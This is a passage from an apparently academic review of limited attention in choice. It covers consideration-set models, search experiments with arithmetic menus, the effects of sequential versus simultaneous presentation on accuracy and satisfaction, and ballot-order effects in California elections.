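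Without some restriction on E, choices reveal nothing about preferences. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026), in *Revealed Attentional Interference*, give a short proof that covers choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose someone takes option a 70% of the time and option b 30% of the time. If she looks only at a on 70% of occasions and only at b on the others, she would choose this way whichever option she preferred. The same kind of assumption can explain any pattern of choices from any menu, under any ranking. We therefore cannot refute the claim that a person has stable preferences but limited attention unless we assume something about how her attention works or record more than her choices.

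### Watching people search

At New York University, Caplin and colleagues gave students menus of dollar amounts written out as sums, such as "four plus eight minus four". Since everyone prefers more money, the experimenters knew which option was best, but the students had to do the arithmetic to find it. A menu had 10, 20 or 40 sums, each with either three or seven additions and subtractions. The amounts averaged about $4 and never exceeded $35, and the students saw a graph of the distribution beforehand. In the basic version, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit, and each student received the value of two of their choices.

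They missed the best option in 38% of rounds, and on average they gave up $3.12, or 17% of what they could have had.

| Number of sums | Missed the best, short sums | Missed the best, long sums | Average loss, short sums | Average loss, long sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 24% | $0.41 | $1.69 |
| 20 | 22% | 56% | $1.10 | $4.00 |
| 40 | 29% | 65% | $2.30 | $7.12 |

The students might have overlooked the best sum, or they might have read them all and miscalculated. To find out which, Caplin and colleagues had 76 students choose from the same menus in a version that recorded their choices over time. Students could change their selection at any point during two minutes. They learned only afterwards which moment, drawn at random, would count for payment, so they had an incentive to keep selecting whichever sum seemed best so far.

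A switch from one sum to another is more informative than a final choice, because the student must have known about the sum she gave up. Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, show what else can be inferred about a satisficer from such records. Suppose x and y are the only options, and she selects x and then switches to y. She prefers y to x, and x must fall below her threshold, or she would have stopped there. If she later settles on x from a menu of x and z, she must have looked at z too, because finding x would not have stopped her, so she prefers x to z. If she then chose z over y, her behaviour would be inconsistent with satisficing, whatever her preferences and threshold.

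Someone who works out one sum at a time and keeps the best should switch only to larger amounts. Almost 70% of the students behaved this way in more than 90% of their observed selections. Of the 76 students, 68 fitted the pattern better than 95% of simulated students who switched at random. Students fitted the pattern about equally well on small and large menus, even though they missed the best sum far more often on large ones.

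These 68 students also tended to stop once they had found a large enough amount. The table gives the estimated thresholds.

| Number of sums | Short sums | Long sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A single threshold for each type of menu correctly described between 78% and 90% of decisions to stop or go on, compared with 50% for guessing, though it described a few students very badly. Students who found a large amount straight away stopped early, and those who switched most often took longest, so they were not simply searching for a fixed time.

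Miscalculation alone cannot explain the results. With 40 short sums, the errors needed to account for the students' choices have a standard deviation of about $3.50, nearly as much as the average sum was worth. Even with errors this large, a model in which students read everything predicts that they would miss the best of 40 long sums 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time. The model also predicts more switches to smaller amounts than students made. Still, some students probably did misread or skip long sums. Among those who worked down the screen, 42% of the observations for long sums were inconsistent with their having correctly valued every sum listed above their current selection, compared with about 8% for short sums.

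About 53% of the students searched mostly from top to bottom, and they were less likely to find the best sum the further down the screen it was. For the others, its position had no significant effect. In another experiment, 21 students chose from menus that mixed simple and complicated sums. Fourteen mostly worked down the screen and 11 mostly went from simple sums to complicated ones, with eight doing both. Students could therefore miss a good option because it was low on the screen or looked complicated.

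The students' thresholds only partly matched those of an optimal searcher. They settled for less when the sums were longer, as an optimal searcher would, but they also held out for more when there were more sums, although the number of sums should not affect the threshold if each look takes the same effort. When the computer recorded choices over time, further searching became less likely to affect the payment as the round went on, so the threshold should have fallen. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that it did. They suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking through more of a large selection also teaches people what is available.

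The method of recording choices also had some effect. Averaged over the six types of menu, students failed to choose the best sum 34% of the time in the basic version, 40% when they had a two-minute limit, and 44% when the computer also picked a random moment to determine payment.

### Why people may keep the default when the menu grows

Many menus include a default, which the chooser keeps if she takes nothing else. Some experiments found that people kept the default more often when they had more alternatives, but others did not. In *Rational Choice Overload*, de Lara and Dean (2024) use the term "choice overload" only for this effect, and ask whether someone who searches sensibly could show it.

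A searcher who gives up the default on a small menu will also give it up when options are added, provided that every look costs the same and she knows how the options' values are distributed. If she gives it up on the small menu, the default must be below her threshold and the menu must contain something better. Both facts remain true on the larger menu. She will therefore search until she finds an option that reaches her threshold or has seen everything, and either way she ends up with something better than the default.

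Fatigue changes this. Suppose she is willing to look at one alternative, but is then too tired to look at another and would rather keep the default. She always takes a good alternative if it is the only one. Adding a bad alternative makes her keep the default half the time, if she is equally likely to see either first. The same happens if she decides in advance to look at only one alternative.

Under the standard model, only a good option can stop a search. A bad option can also stop it if the customer is learning about the menu as she searches. De Lara and Dean describe a customer who doesn't know whether a shop sells good jam or bad. After a few poor jars, she may reasonably conclude that the shop's jam is bad and leave, even though there is an excellent jar on the next shelf.

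To test these explanations, de Lara and Dean ran an online experiment with 621 people. The default was worth six points, at 50 cents a point, and the alternatives were sums with five additions or subtractions. Participants had to uncover the sums in a fixed order, with a pause of about three seconds between them, and could stop at any time. The 307 people in the main condition knew that all the values on a menu came from either a good distribution or a bad one, with equal probability. The table shows how often they kept the default even though a better option was available.

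| Options, including the default | Kept the default |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 11 | 38% |
| 16 | 41% |
| 21 | 44% |

On average, people kept the default 32 percentage points more often on the larger menus than on menus of two. Of this increase, 16 points came from people who started to search but stopped before uncovering anything better, only four from people who never started, and 12 from people who kept the default after uncovering a better sum. This last group may have miscalculated the sum or uncovered sums without reading them.

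People were also more likely to keep the default when the first sum better than it came later in the order. This counts against two older explanations of choice overload: that large menus put people off deciding, and that people take a large menu as a sign of poor quality. If either were right, people would stop before uncovering any sums, and the position of the first better one would make no difference.

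The evidence suggests both fatigue and learning. The chance that people had stopped rose by about three percentage points with each further sum they could have uncovered, controlling for the sums they had seen. People were also more likely to have stopped if the earlier sums suggested the bad distribution, which would not have mattered if they had decided in advance how many sums to look at. The evidence linking beliefs about the distribution to the final choice is less secure, because the link was significant mostly on menus where at least eight poor sums came before the first better one, and there were at most 207 such menus.

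The other 314 participants knew that all values came from a single distribution, so they had nothing to learn from the early sums. They still kept the default more often on large menus, but the increase was smaller than in the first group, because they kept it more often than that group when there was just one alternative. The sums they had seen also had less influence on when they stopped. This fits the learning explanation, although learning should have made the groups differ on large menus rather than small ones.

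A default can also make people search harder. In *Choosing to search*, Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2025) theorize that comparing every option with the default raises a person's threshold and so leads to a better choice. The people who decide to search are also those with higher thresholds.

### Inferring attention from final choices

Outside the laboratory, an observer rarely sees people search, but can still infer some of the options they considered by assuming that attention follows certain rules. Dean describes one such approach, by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, who assume that removing an option the chooser was not considering leaves her consideration set unchanged. So if removing an option changes her choice, she must have been considering it.

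The accountant chose the bank job from all three offers, but the hospital job when only the bank and the hospital were on offer. Removing the school job changed her choice, so she must have considered it, and since she chose the bank job over it, she prefers the bank to the school. We cannot tell from her choices whether she prefers the bank to the hospital, because she may have overlooked the hospital's letter when she had three offers, or the bank's letter when she had two.

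The theory implies that such comparisons never form a cycle, so an observer who collects them all can test it. If there is no cycle, some ranking and some pattern of attention can explain the choices. But Dean points out that the method reveals nothing about someone who never violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, because she may have considered everything and chosen the best, or considered only what she chose.

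The assumption about removed options holds for some readers but not others. A student who always reads the first three papers satisfies it, because removing a later paper does not change what she reads. It fails for a student who reads the first, middle and last of seven papers, because if we remove papers 2 and 3, which she had not read, paper 5 becomes the middle one and she reads it instead of paper 4.

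An observer can learn more if he knows where the search began. Masatlioglu and Nakajima (2013), in *Choice by iterative search*, give the example of a shopper who looks up one camera on a website and then looks at others the site recommends. If she starts with camera y and buys camera x, she prefers x to y. If she buys the camera she started with, she may have looked at nothing else, so her choice reveals nothing about her preferences.

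They also study a more specific procedure in which each product has its own page of recommendations. The shopper looks at the products recommended on the current page, moves to the page of the one she likes best, and stops when a page recommends nothing better than its own product. Suppose she likes x best, then y, then z. The page for z recommends y but not x, and the page for y recommends x. Starting from z, she goes to y and then buys x. If y is out of stock, she never finds x and buys z, so removing a product she would not have bought changes her choice from the best option to the worst.

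These two purchases also reveal her path and her preferences. Under this procedure, what she looks at next depends only on the best product she has found so far, so removing y can affect her purchase only if y was at some point the best she had found. She must have preferred y to z, where she started, and x to y. If recommendations could depend in any way on what she had already seen, the observer could not reconstruct her path, because a single step from z to x would explain the same purchase.

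Another approach uses how often people choose each option. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) assume that a person notices each option with a fixed probability, whatever else is available, and takes the best one she notices. Suppose she prefers *b* to *a*, notices *b* 60% of the time and *a* 50% of the time, and keeps the default if she notices neither. She takes *b* 60% of the time and *a* 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4), because she takes *a* only when she notices it and misses *b*.

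Removing b raises a's share from 20% to 50%, but removing a leaves b's share at 60%. The observer can infer from this asymmetry that she prefers b. He can also infer that she notices b 60% of the time, because a's share grows by a factor of 2.5, which is 1/(1 − 0.6). These inferences about preferences and attention require the strong assumption that her chance of noticing an option does not depend on what else is on the menu. The assumption fails for someone who has time to read only three papers, because she cannot be equally likely to read a given paper from a list of four and from a list of 40.

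### Reading a list to a random depth

People who stop reading a list early miss the options at the end, so changing the order changes what they see. In *A Model of Stochastic Choice From Lists*, Ishii, Kovach and Ulku (2020) study someone who reads down to a random depth and then chooses from what she has read. They prove that, by varying only the order of the options, one can infer from her choices both the probability that she stops at each depth and how she chooses from the options she has seen.

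Suppose she prefers z to y and y to x. She reads one option with probability 0.5, two with probability 0.3 and all three with probability 0.2. From the list (x, y, z), she takes x if she stops after one option, y if she stops after two, and z if she reads all three.

| List | Share choosing x | Share choosing y | Share choosing z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y, z) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| (x, z, y) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
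| (y, x, z) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (y, z, x) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (z, x, y) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (z, y, x) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An observer who saw only the choices from the first list might think x was the favourite. The shares would also fit someone who reads the whole list but whose tastes change from day to day, so that she likes x best half the time. Reversing the list distinguishes the two, because someone who read everything would choose each option as often as before, whereas our reader, who doesn't always read the whole list, takes z every time.

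She always takes z when it comes first, so the observer can infer that z is her favourite. She will then take z whenever she reaches it, so its share in last place, 0.2, is the probability that she reads all three options. Its share in second place, 0.5, is the probability that she reads at least two. She therefore reads exactly two with probability 0.3 and only one with probability 0.5. When the order is (y, x, z), she takes y whenever she doesn't reach z, even if she has read x, so she prefers y to x.

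An observer can recover depth even if her tastes also vary, provided they do not depend on how far she reads. The observer records how often she takes each of x, y and z when it is last. She can take the last option only if she has read the whole list, and in that case her chances of taking x, y and z add up to one. The three recorded shares therefore add up to the probability of reading to the end. For example, if she likes z best 60% of the time and x best 40% of the time, the shares are 0.12 for z, 0.08 for x and 0 for y, which again add up to 0.2.

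This calculation assumes that order affects only what she reads. Suppose someone reads every list to the end, regards all three options as equally good, and breaks ties in favour of the first. She always takes the first option, as does someone who reads only that option. We cannot tell these two people apart by reordering the list, although the one who reads the whole list satisfies partition independence.

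### Options that compete for attention

When people have limited time, each additional option may draw attention away from the others. In *Attention Overload*, Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2026) build a theory on this idea alone, assuming that when a menu grows, a person becomes no more likely to consider any option already on it. She may still look at more options in total. For example, if she looks at three random options on a menu of six and four on a menu of 12, her chance of seeing a particular option falls from a half to a third.

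This differs from choice overload. Suppose there are two alternatives to a default. One person looks at both alternatives half the time and at neither the rest of the time, while another always looks at exactly one, picked at random. Both people consider each alternative half the time, but only the first person ever ignores both.

The assumption allows an observer to rule out some rankings. If a person considers an option a on a small menu, she ends up with a or something better. So the share of choices going to a or something better is at least the probability that she considers a. By assumption, that probability is no lower than on a larger menu, where it is in turn at least as high as a's share of choices. Therefore,

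share of a or better on the small menu ≥ share of a on the larger menu.

The person who could examine only two options never took b when only a and b were available, but took it a third of the time when c was there as well. If she preferred b to a, she would have taken b from the smaller menu at least a third of the time. She must therefore prefer a to b. The rise in b's share reveals that b is worse than a because adding c could help b only by distracting her from something better.

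The same reasoning would mislead an observer of the employers who sampled by position. The fifth candidate's share rose from 14% on the list of seven to 39% on the list of nine. The inequality would imply that somebody on the shorter list was better than her, although she was the best. The theory fails here because the two new applicants moved her to the middle, which drew attention to her. Cattaneo and colleagues show that their assumption holds if each person goes through the options in an order that does not depend on the menu and stops after some number of them. This condition covers the 39% of students who picked the first three papers, if they would do so on any list, but not the 19% who picked the first, middle and last.

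Another version of the theory applies to lists, such as search results, when people have different tastes. The observer sees the order of the list and compares menus with different options available. The main added assumption is that the chance of reaching the next item equals the chance of reaching the current one multiplied by a probability of continuing. The observer can then work out what people would have chosen had they read the whole list. Cattaneo and colleagues tried this on data from Wang and Zhu's experiment on ways of travelling. For each of six pairs of options, they estimated the share of people who preferred one to the other. The estimates were close to the rankings participants gave when asked directly, and the method had not used those rankings.

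Advertisements and recommendations also direct attention, and an observer can often see how frequently they appear. In the theory of Cheung and colleagues, such a cue reaches the chooser with some probability, and may then displace options she would otherwise have considered. Suppose a website always promotes one product, which a certain shopper would buy whenever she considered it. If she buys it 30% of the time, the promotion reaches her at most 30% of the time. It might have no effect, because she might have considered the product anyway. To show that a cue has some effect, Cheung and colleagues need a further assumption about how her attention would work without it.

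### When past picks stay in view

A person's earlier choices can show which options she knows about. Lim (2023), in *Choice and Attention Across Time*, assumes that once someone has chosen an option, she considers it whenever it is available again. In his example, a traveller chooses Hawaii when she could also have gone to Penang, an island in Malaysia, but she may never have heard of Penang. Later, a conference takes her to that part of the world, and she discovers and visits Penang. If she chooses Hawaii over Penang after that, she does so because she prefers it.

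Limited attention can stay hidden until such a change. Before the conference, the traveller might choose Hawaii from every menu that contains it, and so look fully rational. Her later switch to Penang, which she discovered on a trip when Hawaii was not an option, shows that she had been overlooking something better.

Lim's assumption can also settle what the accountant's separate choices left open. When she has made no earlier choices, she takes the bank job from all three offers but the hospital job when the school's offer is removed. If an observer can have her choose from both menus, one after the other, the observer should see one of these patterns.

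| What she prefers | Pair first, then all three | All three first, then the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Hospital, then bank | Bank, then bank |
| The hospital | Hospital, then hospital | Bank, then hospital |

If she prefers the bank, for example, she may overlook it in the pair and take the hospital. She then notices the bank among the three offers, compares it with the hospital, which she now remembers, and switches. Whenever she switches, she prefers the later choice.

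A repeated choice is harder to interpret. She may have stuck with the hospital job because she prefers it, or because she favours whatever she chose before. Participants in the elimination format of Besedeš and colleagues seem to have favoured their earlier choices in this way. Presenting the menus in the other order would help distinguish the two explanations, since someone who sticks with her first choice would then repeat her choice of the bank. But she cannot go through the second order unaffected by the first. The observer would need a second person with the same tastes and habits of attention, or large groups randomly assigned to the two orders.

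## Laboratory comparisons of sequential and simultaneous presentation

To isolate the effect of sequential presentation, experimenters show randomly assigned groups the same options and change only the display. One group sees all the options on a single screen, and another sees them one after another. Because assignment is random, the groups should have similar tastes on average, so a large difference between their choices is likely to come from the format.

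### How often people find the best option

In *Choosing One at a Time?*, Basu and Savani (2017) asked 201 Americans to imagine buying a phone, a camera, a laptop, a fridge and a microwave. For each product, participants chose among six models described by five attributes, such as battery life and memory. One model had the higher of two possible values on all five attributes, while each of the others had the higher value on only two. It was therefore the right choice for anyone who preferred the higher values, however they weighted the attributes.

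People in the sequential group moved between models with "continue" and "back" buttons. They looked through all six once and then went through them again to choose, so they could return to any model, though this took some clicking. They chose the best model 75% of the time, compared with 84% for people who saw all six together. The difference is 0.39 times the standard deviation of participants' scores (Cohen's d).

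Later experiments used harder problems. In one, participants running an imaginary restaurant chose among five suppliers, and Basu and Savani counted the one with the lowest unit price as the best choice. In others, participants chose among five lotteries, each paying one amount on heads and another on tails. Two lotteries always tied for the highest average payout, and the less variable of the two counted as the best.

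| What counted as best | Participants | Shown together | Shown one at a time | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on every attribute | 201 | 84% | 75% | 0.39 |
| Lowest unit price | 472 | 61% | 55% | 0.21 |
| Best lottery, ten choices | 294 | 63% | 46% | 0.52 |
| Best lottery, five choices, writing down thoughts | 214 | 53% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Best lottery, five choices, after a memory test | 183 | 50% | 36% | 0.46 |

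The result for consumer products is the clearest, because hardly anyone has a reason to prefer a model other than the "best" one. A restaurant that needs only 21 ounces of ground cloves, however, would spend less by buying that amount for $84 than by buying 33 ounces from the "best" supplier for $102.30. A cautious person might also prefer a lottery paying $52 or $58 to the "best" one, which pays $44 or $96. Random assignment should have spread such people evenly between the formats, so they alone cannot explain the gap. But seeing lotteries one at a time may make people more cautious, which would not be a mistake.

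### Memory or depth of comparison

People who see options one at a time have to remember the earlier ones, and they find it harder to compare options attribute by attribute. Basu and Savani argue that they choose worse because they compare the options less deeply, not because they forget them.

In one experiment, participants wrote down their thoughts after each choice, and a computer program scored how much of their wording referred to thinking. Those who had seen the lotteries together scored 24.8, compared with 22.6 for those who had seen them in sequence. This is weak evidence that they compared the lotteries more deeply, because the difference in wording statistically accounted for less than two of the 13 percentage points between the formats, and participants described their thoughts only after choosing.

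Another experiment began with a test of working memory, in which people had to remember letters while checking sums. Among those who then saw the lotteries together, the estimated success rate rose from 42% for someone one standard deviation below the average memory score to 58% for someone one standard deviation above it. Among those who saw the lotteries one at a time, it fell from 39% to 33%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If sequential presentation led to worse choices by overloading memory, a good memory should have helped this second group most.

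Basu and Savani also gave 1,016 people in three experiments something to memorise while they chose. Some memorised a string of six or seven different digits or letters, and others something trivial, such as a single 7. People who saw the options together still did better than those who saw them one at a time, by 9, 24 and 8 percentage points. The harder memory task had no significant effect on choices or on this difference.

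Participants in these tests could go back, so someone who forgot an earlier lottery lost only a few seconds. Memory may matter much more when a person cannot return to an option or cannot taste a wine again, so the tests do not show that memory is unimportant in every sequential choice.

In the last experiment, some participants had to judge simple sums as true or false, with a new one every five seconds, while they chose. Without this distraction, people picked the best lottery 45% of the time when they saw all five together and 27% of the time when they saw them one at a time. With it, the figures were 29% and 24%, and the difference was no longer significant. Basu and Savani conclude that simultaneous presentation helps people only if they have enough attention to compare the options. But picking at random would give the best lottery 20% of the time, and the sequential group scored only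 27% without the distraction, so its score had little room to fall.

The effort of clicking could also explain much of this evidence. When lotteries appear on separate screens, comparing the first with the fifth takes several clicks rather than a glance. A person who weighs the effort of each extra look would make fewer comparisons in the sequential format, and would find the best option less often without making any error of reasoning.

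### When easier comparison helps and when it misleads

In their 2019 review, *Choosing among options presented sequentially versus simultaneously*, Basu and Savani argue that people compare options feature by feature when they see them together, but judge each one as a whole when they see them one at a time.

Police line-ups provide a test outside shopping and gambling, and they have a right answer because the suspect either committed the crime or did not. A witness may see six faces side by side or one at a time. The review concludes that witnesses judge more accurately when they see the faces together. It cites Wixted and Mickes's explanation that seeing the faces side by side makes shared features obvious and directs witnesses to the features that differ. For example, if everyone in the line-up is a young man with a beard, the beard cannot help a witness identify the culprit.

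Unlike a shopper in these experiments, a witness may be right to pick nobody. A format that only made witnesses more reluctant to pick would protect innocent suspects but let more guilty ones go, without helping witnesses tell them apart. Researchers can therefore compare the formats fairly by measuring how often witnesses pick the guilty suspect under each format when they pick innocent suspects at the same rate in both.

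Easier comparison can also make people's choices more consistent. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues gave people ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Those who saw all ten pairs together were more likely to choose as someone with a stable attitude to risk would, taking the safer lottery on one side of a single cutoff and the riskier one on the other.

But people who focus on differences may ignore what the options have in common. They tend to judge the gap between 700 and 900 on a 1,000-point scale as larger than the gap between 7 and 9 on a 10-point scale, and the review reports that this happens more often when they see the options together. Jang and Yoon found a similar drawback with three hotels that traded off access against amenities. People were more drawn to the middle hotel when they saw all three at once. An option that people choose because it is in the middle can lose its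 appeal when the other options change. Simultaneous presentation may therefore lead to more violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives on menus with difficult trade-offs, even though it helps people find an option that is best on every attribute.

### Satisfaction and the hope of something better

No chocolate or wine is best for everyone, so experimenters who use them ask people how much they like what they chose and whether they want to keep it. In the first experiment in *Eternal Quest for the Best* (Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar, 2013), 87 people read descriptions of five gourmet chocolates, chose one and tasted it. Those who had seen the descriptions together rated their satisfaction at 6.22 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.65 for those who had seen them one at a time. The experimenters then offered people a chance to win a box of the chocolate they had chosen, and let them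 switch to one of the other four or to an unknown chocolate from the same shop.

Mogilner and colleagues also ran two studies outside the laboratory. At a nail salon, 39 customers chose a polish and could later take home a free bottle of a different colour. At a wine tasting, 129 students and staff of Stanford's business school tried four Italian reds and chose a free bottle, which they could later swap. The table shows how many people kept their first choice.

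| Study | Recall in the sequential format | Shown together | Shown one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates, first experiment | Yes | 75% | 26% |
| Nail polish | No | 83% | 43% |
| Chocolates, second experiment | No | 54% | 29% |
| Wine | Yes | 84% | 65% |
| Wine | No | 84% | 40% |

The options differed in every study, but none was objectively best. Choices did not differ significantly between the formats, so people who saw the options one at a time chose much the same things as people who saw them together, but were less attached to them. However, the groups were small, so the studies could have missed moderate differences in choices.

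Mogilner and colleagues attribute the results to hope. People who see options one at a time imagine that a better one may still come, and this reduces their enjoyment of the one they choose. At the wine tasting, both sequential groups reported more hope for a better option than the group that tasted the wines together, but only those who could not go back to an earlier wine reported more regret. Nearly everyone who switched chose a wine they had not tasted.

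Two manipulations support this account. In the first chocolate experiment, the figures in the table come from people who had to remember a two-digit number. When others had to remember ten digits, which left them less capacity to imagine something better, 70% of the sequential group and 71% of the simultaneous group kept their choice. In the second chocolate experiment, some people first wrote about a time they felt hope. Among those who then saw the chocolates together, satisfaction fell from 6.2 to 5.6, and the share switching to the unknown chocolate rose from 2% to 29%.

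The format also affected how people expected the unknown chocolate to compare with their own. In the first experiment, people with the easy memory task expected it to taste better if they had seen the options one at a time, and worse if they had seen them together. Both groups had the same information about the unknown chocolate, so the format gave them no reason to expect different things of it. But the sequential group had enjoyed its own chocolates less, so the unknown one didn't have to be as good to taste better than theirs.

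### Does a late find increase commitment?

Hur, Woolley and Tu (2026) found that people were more committed to an option if it came last. In a simulated tour of five flats, 476 people chose the one with the highest ratings. They planned to rent it for about a month and a half longer if they had seen it last instead of first. In another study, one of five wines carried a "staff pick" label, and people who chose it could enter a draw for either a $30 bottle of it or a $20 gift card. Of these people, 31% preferred the wine when it had come last and 17% when it had come first.

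In these studies, everyone saw the full set again before choosing, so they did not need to remember earlier options. The preferred option was more attractive on paper, but it was the same option in both orders. Most of the main results cover only people who chose that option, which could bias the comparison if order affected who chose it. However, the wine result was almost the same when Hur and colleagues included everyone.

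Their explanation is that a search seems more worthwhile when it ends with the thing one wants. They tested this with 700 people by varying the order of five flats and how they were displayed. The table gives the planned lease length, converted from a seven-point scale.

| Display | Preferred flat first or on the left | Preferred flat last or on the right |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 17.2 months | 21.3 months |
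| Together | 17.5 months | 18.9 months |

Position mattered significantly less when people saw the flats all at once. In a similar study with charities, position had an effect when people searched for themselves but not when they watched someone else's search on a screen, although the difference between the two conditions was only borderline significant.

The results of Hur and colleagues mostly do not contradict those of Mogilner and colleagues. Hur and colleagues studied where in a sequence the chosen option came, while Mogilner and colleagues compared sequential with simultaneous presentation. Sequential presentation could make people less committed to their choice on average, even if those who find their favourite last are more committed than those who find it first.

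The results conflict on one point. Averaged over both positions, people in the flat experiment planned leases about a month longer if they had seen the flats one at a time, and this difference was just significant. Mogilner and colleagues would predict the reverse. Star ratings made one flat clearly the best, which may have left people with little to hope for. A planned lease is also a different measure from refusing to swap a chocolate for an unknown one. Nobody in the flat experiment could swap, so it does not show whether hope would have led them to do so.

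Liu and Simonson measured commitment by whether people bought the product they had picked from a set of ten. Some people saw the products one at a time and at each step kept their current favourite or replaced it, with no chance to return to a discarded product. Yildiz reports that 45% of them bought their pick, compared with 34% of those who had picked from all ten together. Dhar, cited in Basu and Savani's review, similarly found that people were more likely to put off choosing between equally attractive options when they saw them together. Sequential presentation may thus make it easier to decide to buy something but leave people less content with it afterwards.

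### Which place in the order gains

An experimenter can measure position effects cleanly by making the options identical. In *Order in Choice* (2009), Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues invited 142 people in Ontario to taste what were presented as two, three, four or five local wines and name their favourite at the end. Each person's samples were all the same wine. Tasters could name any sample but could not try it again.

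The first wine sample did well however many samples people tasted. When there were two, about 70% of people preferred the first. When there were four or five, the last sample also did better than those just before it, but only among people who scored well on a questionnaire about wine. Less knowledgeable tasters showed only a preference for the first sample.

Mantonakis and colleagues explain both effects by proposing that tasters compare each new sample with their current favourite, which has an advantage. Suppose that each new sample has a 30% chance of replacing the favourite. With five samples, the first must survive four comparisons, so it wins 0.7⁴ of the time, or 24%. The last needs to win only one, so it wins 30% of the time. The second, third and fourth win 10%, 15% and 21% of the time. On this account, less knowledgeable tasters make fewer comparisons as the tasting goes on, so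 later samples are less likely to be chosen.

The model fits the data closely if we add the assumption that later favourites are harder to replace. It still predicts a small advantage for the last of three samples among knowledgeable tasters, but the data showed no such advantage. The evidence on expertise is also limited, because only 69 people counted as knowledgeable and they were spread over four sequence lengths.

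None of these tasters chose badly, because no sample was better than another. The order could only break ties, as it does for a person who satisfies partition independence. A mix of people who always favour the first of several equal options and people who always favour the last cannot fully explain the choices. With such a mix, the first sample's share would be the same at every length, but it fell from about 70% with two samples to under half with five. The samples may also have tasted different, since the first sip of something can seem stronger than later ones.

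Li and Epley gave people options that were equally good or equally bad. Hur and colleagues report that the last option had an advantage when all the options were desirable and a disadvantage when all were undesirable. But they reverse Basu and Savani's main result in the same summary, so it is not fully reliable. The advantage for desirable options is better supported, because Mantonakis and colleagues also cite Li and Epley for a recency effect. They list the work among studies in which people chose at the end of a sequence, which implies that people could still pick an earlier option.

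An experiment by Bruine de Bruin and Keren suggests why being last might help or hurt an option. People saw three college rooms one at a time. Each room had its own good features but shared its bad ones with the others. Participants paid most attention to what was new about each room, and so rated later rooms more highly. If the rooms had shared their good features and differed in their bad ones, the same habit should have lowered the ratings of later rooms. Identical wines have no distinctive features, which may be why being last helped them less.

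### Which effects depend on the design

In all nine of Basu and Savani's comparisons without the distracting sums, people chose the best option more often when they saw the options simultaneously, by 6 to 24 percentage points. All nine come from one team, six used lotteries from the same set, and no menu had more than six options. Basu and Savani suspect that the advantage disappears on large menus, where seeing everything at once becomes tiring. Consistent with this, people in the experiment by Besedeš and colleagues did no better with 16 lotteries on one screen than with a few at a time.

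The effect on commitment is less consistent. Mogilner and colleagues replicated their result with chocolate, nail polish and wine, with and without recall. But people who saw the options in sequence were slightly more committed to their choice in the flat experiment and made more purchases in Liu and Simonson's. The studies differed in what they measured, whether one option was clearly best, and how much people had to compare each option with a favourite, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

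Several teams have found that position matters more when options come one at a time. Hur and colleagues found this for commitment, and Bruine de Bruin and Keren found it for ratings of college rooms. Bullard and colleagues found it for four equally appealing chocolate cakes, where the advantage of later cakes disappeared when people saw all four together. It is much harder to predict which position will benefit, even for similar products. In an experiment by Biswas, Grewal and Roggeveen, people who sampled equally desirable drinks were more likely to choose the last one, whereas most of the Ontario tasters who had two samples of the same wine preferred the first.

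## Field evidence from ballots, reading lists, contests and shops

Outside the laboratory, good options often get good positions. Online shops put the products they expect to sell at the top of the page. California used to list incumbents first on the ballot in most statewide elections. Figure skaters who score well in the first round of a competition perform later in the second. When the options in a certain position do well, the reason may be the position or the quality of the options there.

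Researchers therefore look for cases where the order is random, or where it rotates so that each option takes each place in turn. Across many randomly ordered lists, the options in first place are on average no better than the rest, so any consistent advantage they have must come from their position.

Even when the order of names is random, comparing average vote shares can overstate the advantage of being listed first. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) uses data on 29,076 local elections in California, where a lottery sets the order. Candidates at the top of the ballot got 33% of the vote on average, and the others got 22.9%. Most of this gap arises because candidates at the top are more likely than the others to come from small races, where the average share is larger. For example, half the candidates in a two-person race are at the top and the average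 share is 50%, while in a ten-person race both figures are 10%. When the study compared races of the same size, the advantage fell to between 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points.

### Ballots

Before each election, California's Secretary of State draws the letters of the alphabet at random, and candidates appear on the ballot in the order of this shuffled alphabet. In local elections, every ballot for a given race has the same order. In statewide races, the order rotates through 80 districts, and the name at the top in one district moves to the bottom in the next.

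Rotation lets researchers compare different orders within a single race, but the comparison can mislead. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy reported that in the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush did 9.5 points better in the Californian districts where he was listed first of seven than in those where he was listed last. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) showed that the districts where Bush was listed first also had more registered Republicans, by a similar margin. Voters had registered before they saw the ballot, so its order could not have caused this difference. California draws the letters once per election, and the rotation then fixes the order in all 80 districts, so a single draw can happen to list a candidate first where he already has more support. When Ho and Imai compared the districts where Bush was listed first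 with all the others, his advantage shrank to about one point, which could easily be due to chance. The Center for Civic Design (2025) still cited a 10-point gain for Bush in its guidance on ballots.

Testing each candidate separately also raises the risk of a false alarm. With seven candidates and a 10% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

To average out such accidents, Ho and Imai pooled results for 473 candidates in 80 statewide races from 1978 to 2002. The table shows how many percentage points candidates gained from being listed first rather than anywhere else on the ballot. For party primaries, the gain is measured as a share of the party's own vote.

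| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Republicans | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| Greens | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Libertarians | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Nonpartisan | 2.0 | 3.4 |

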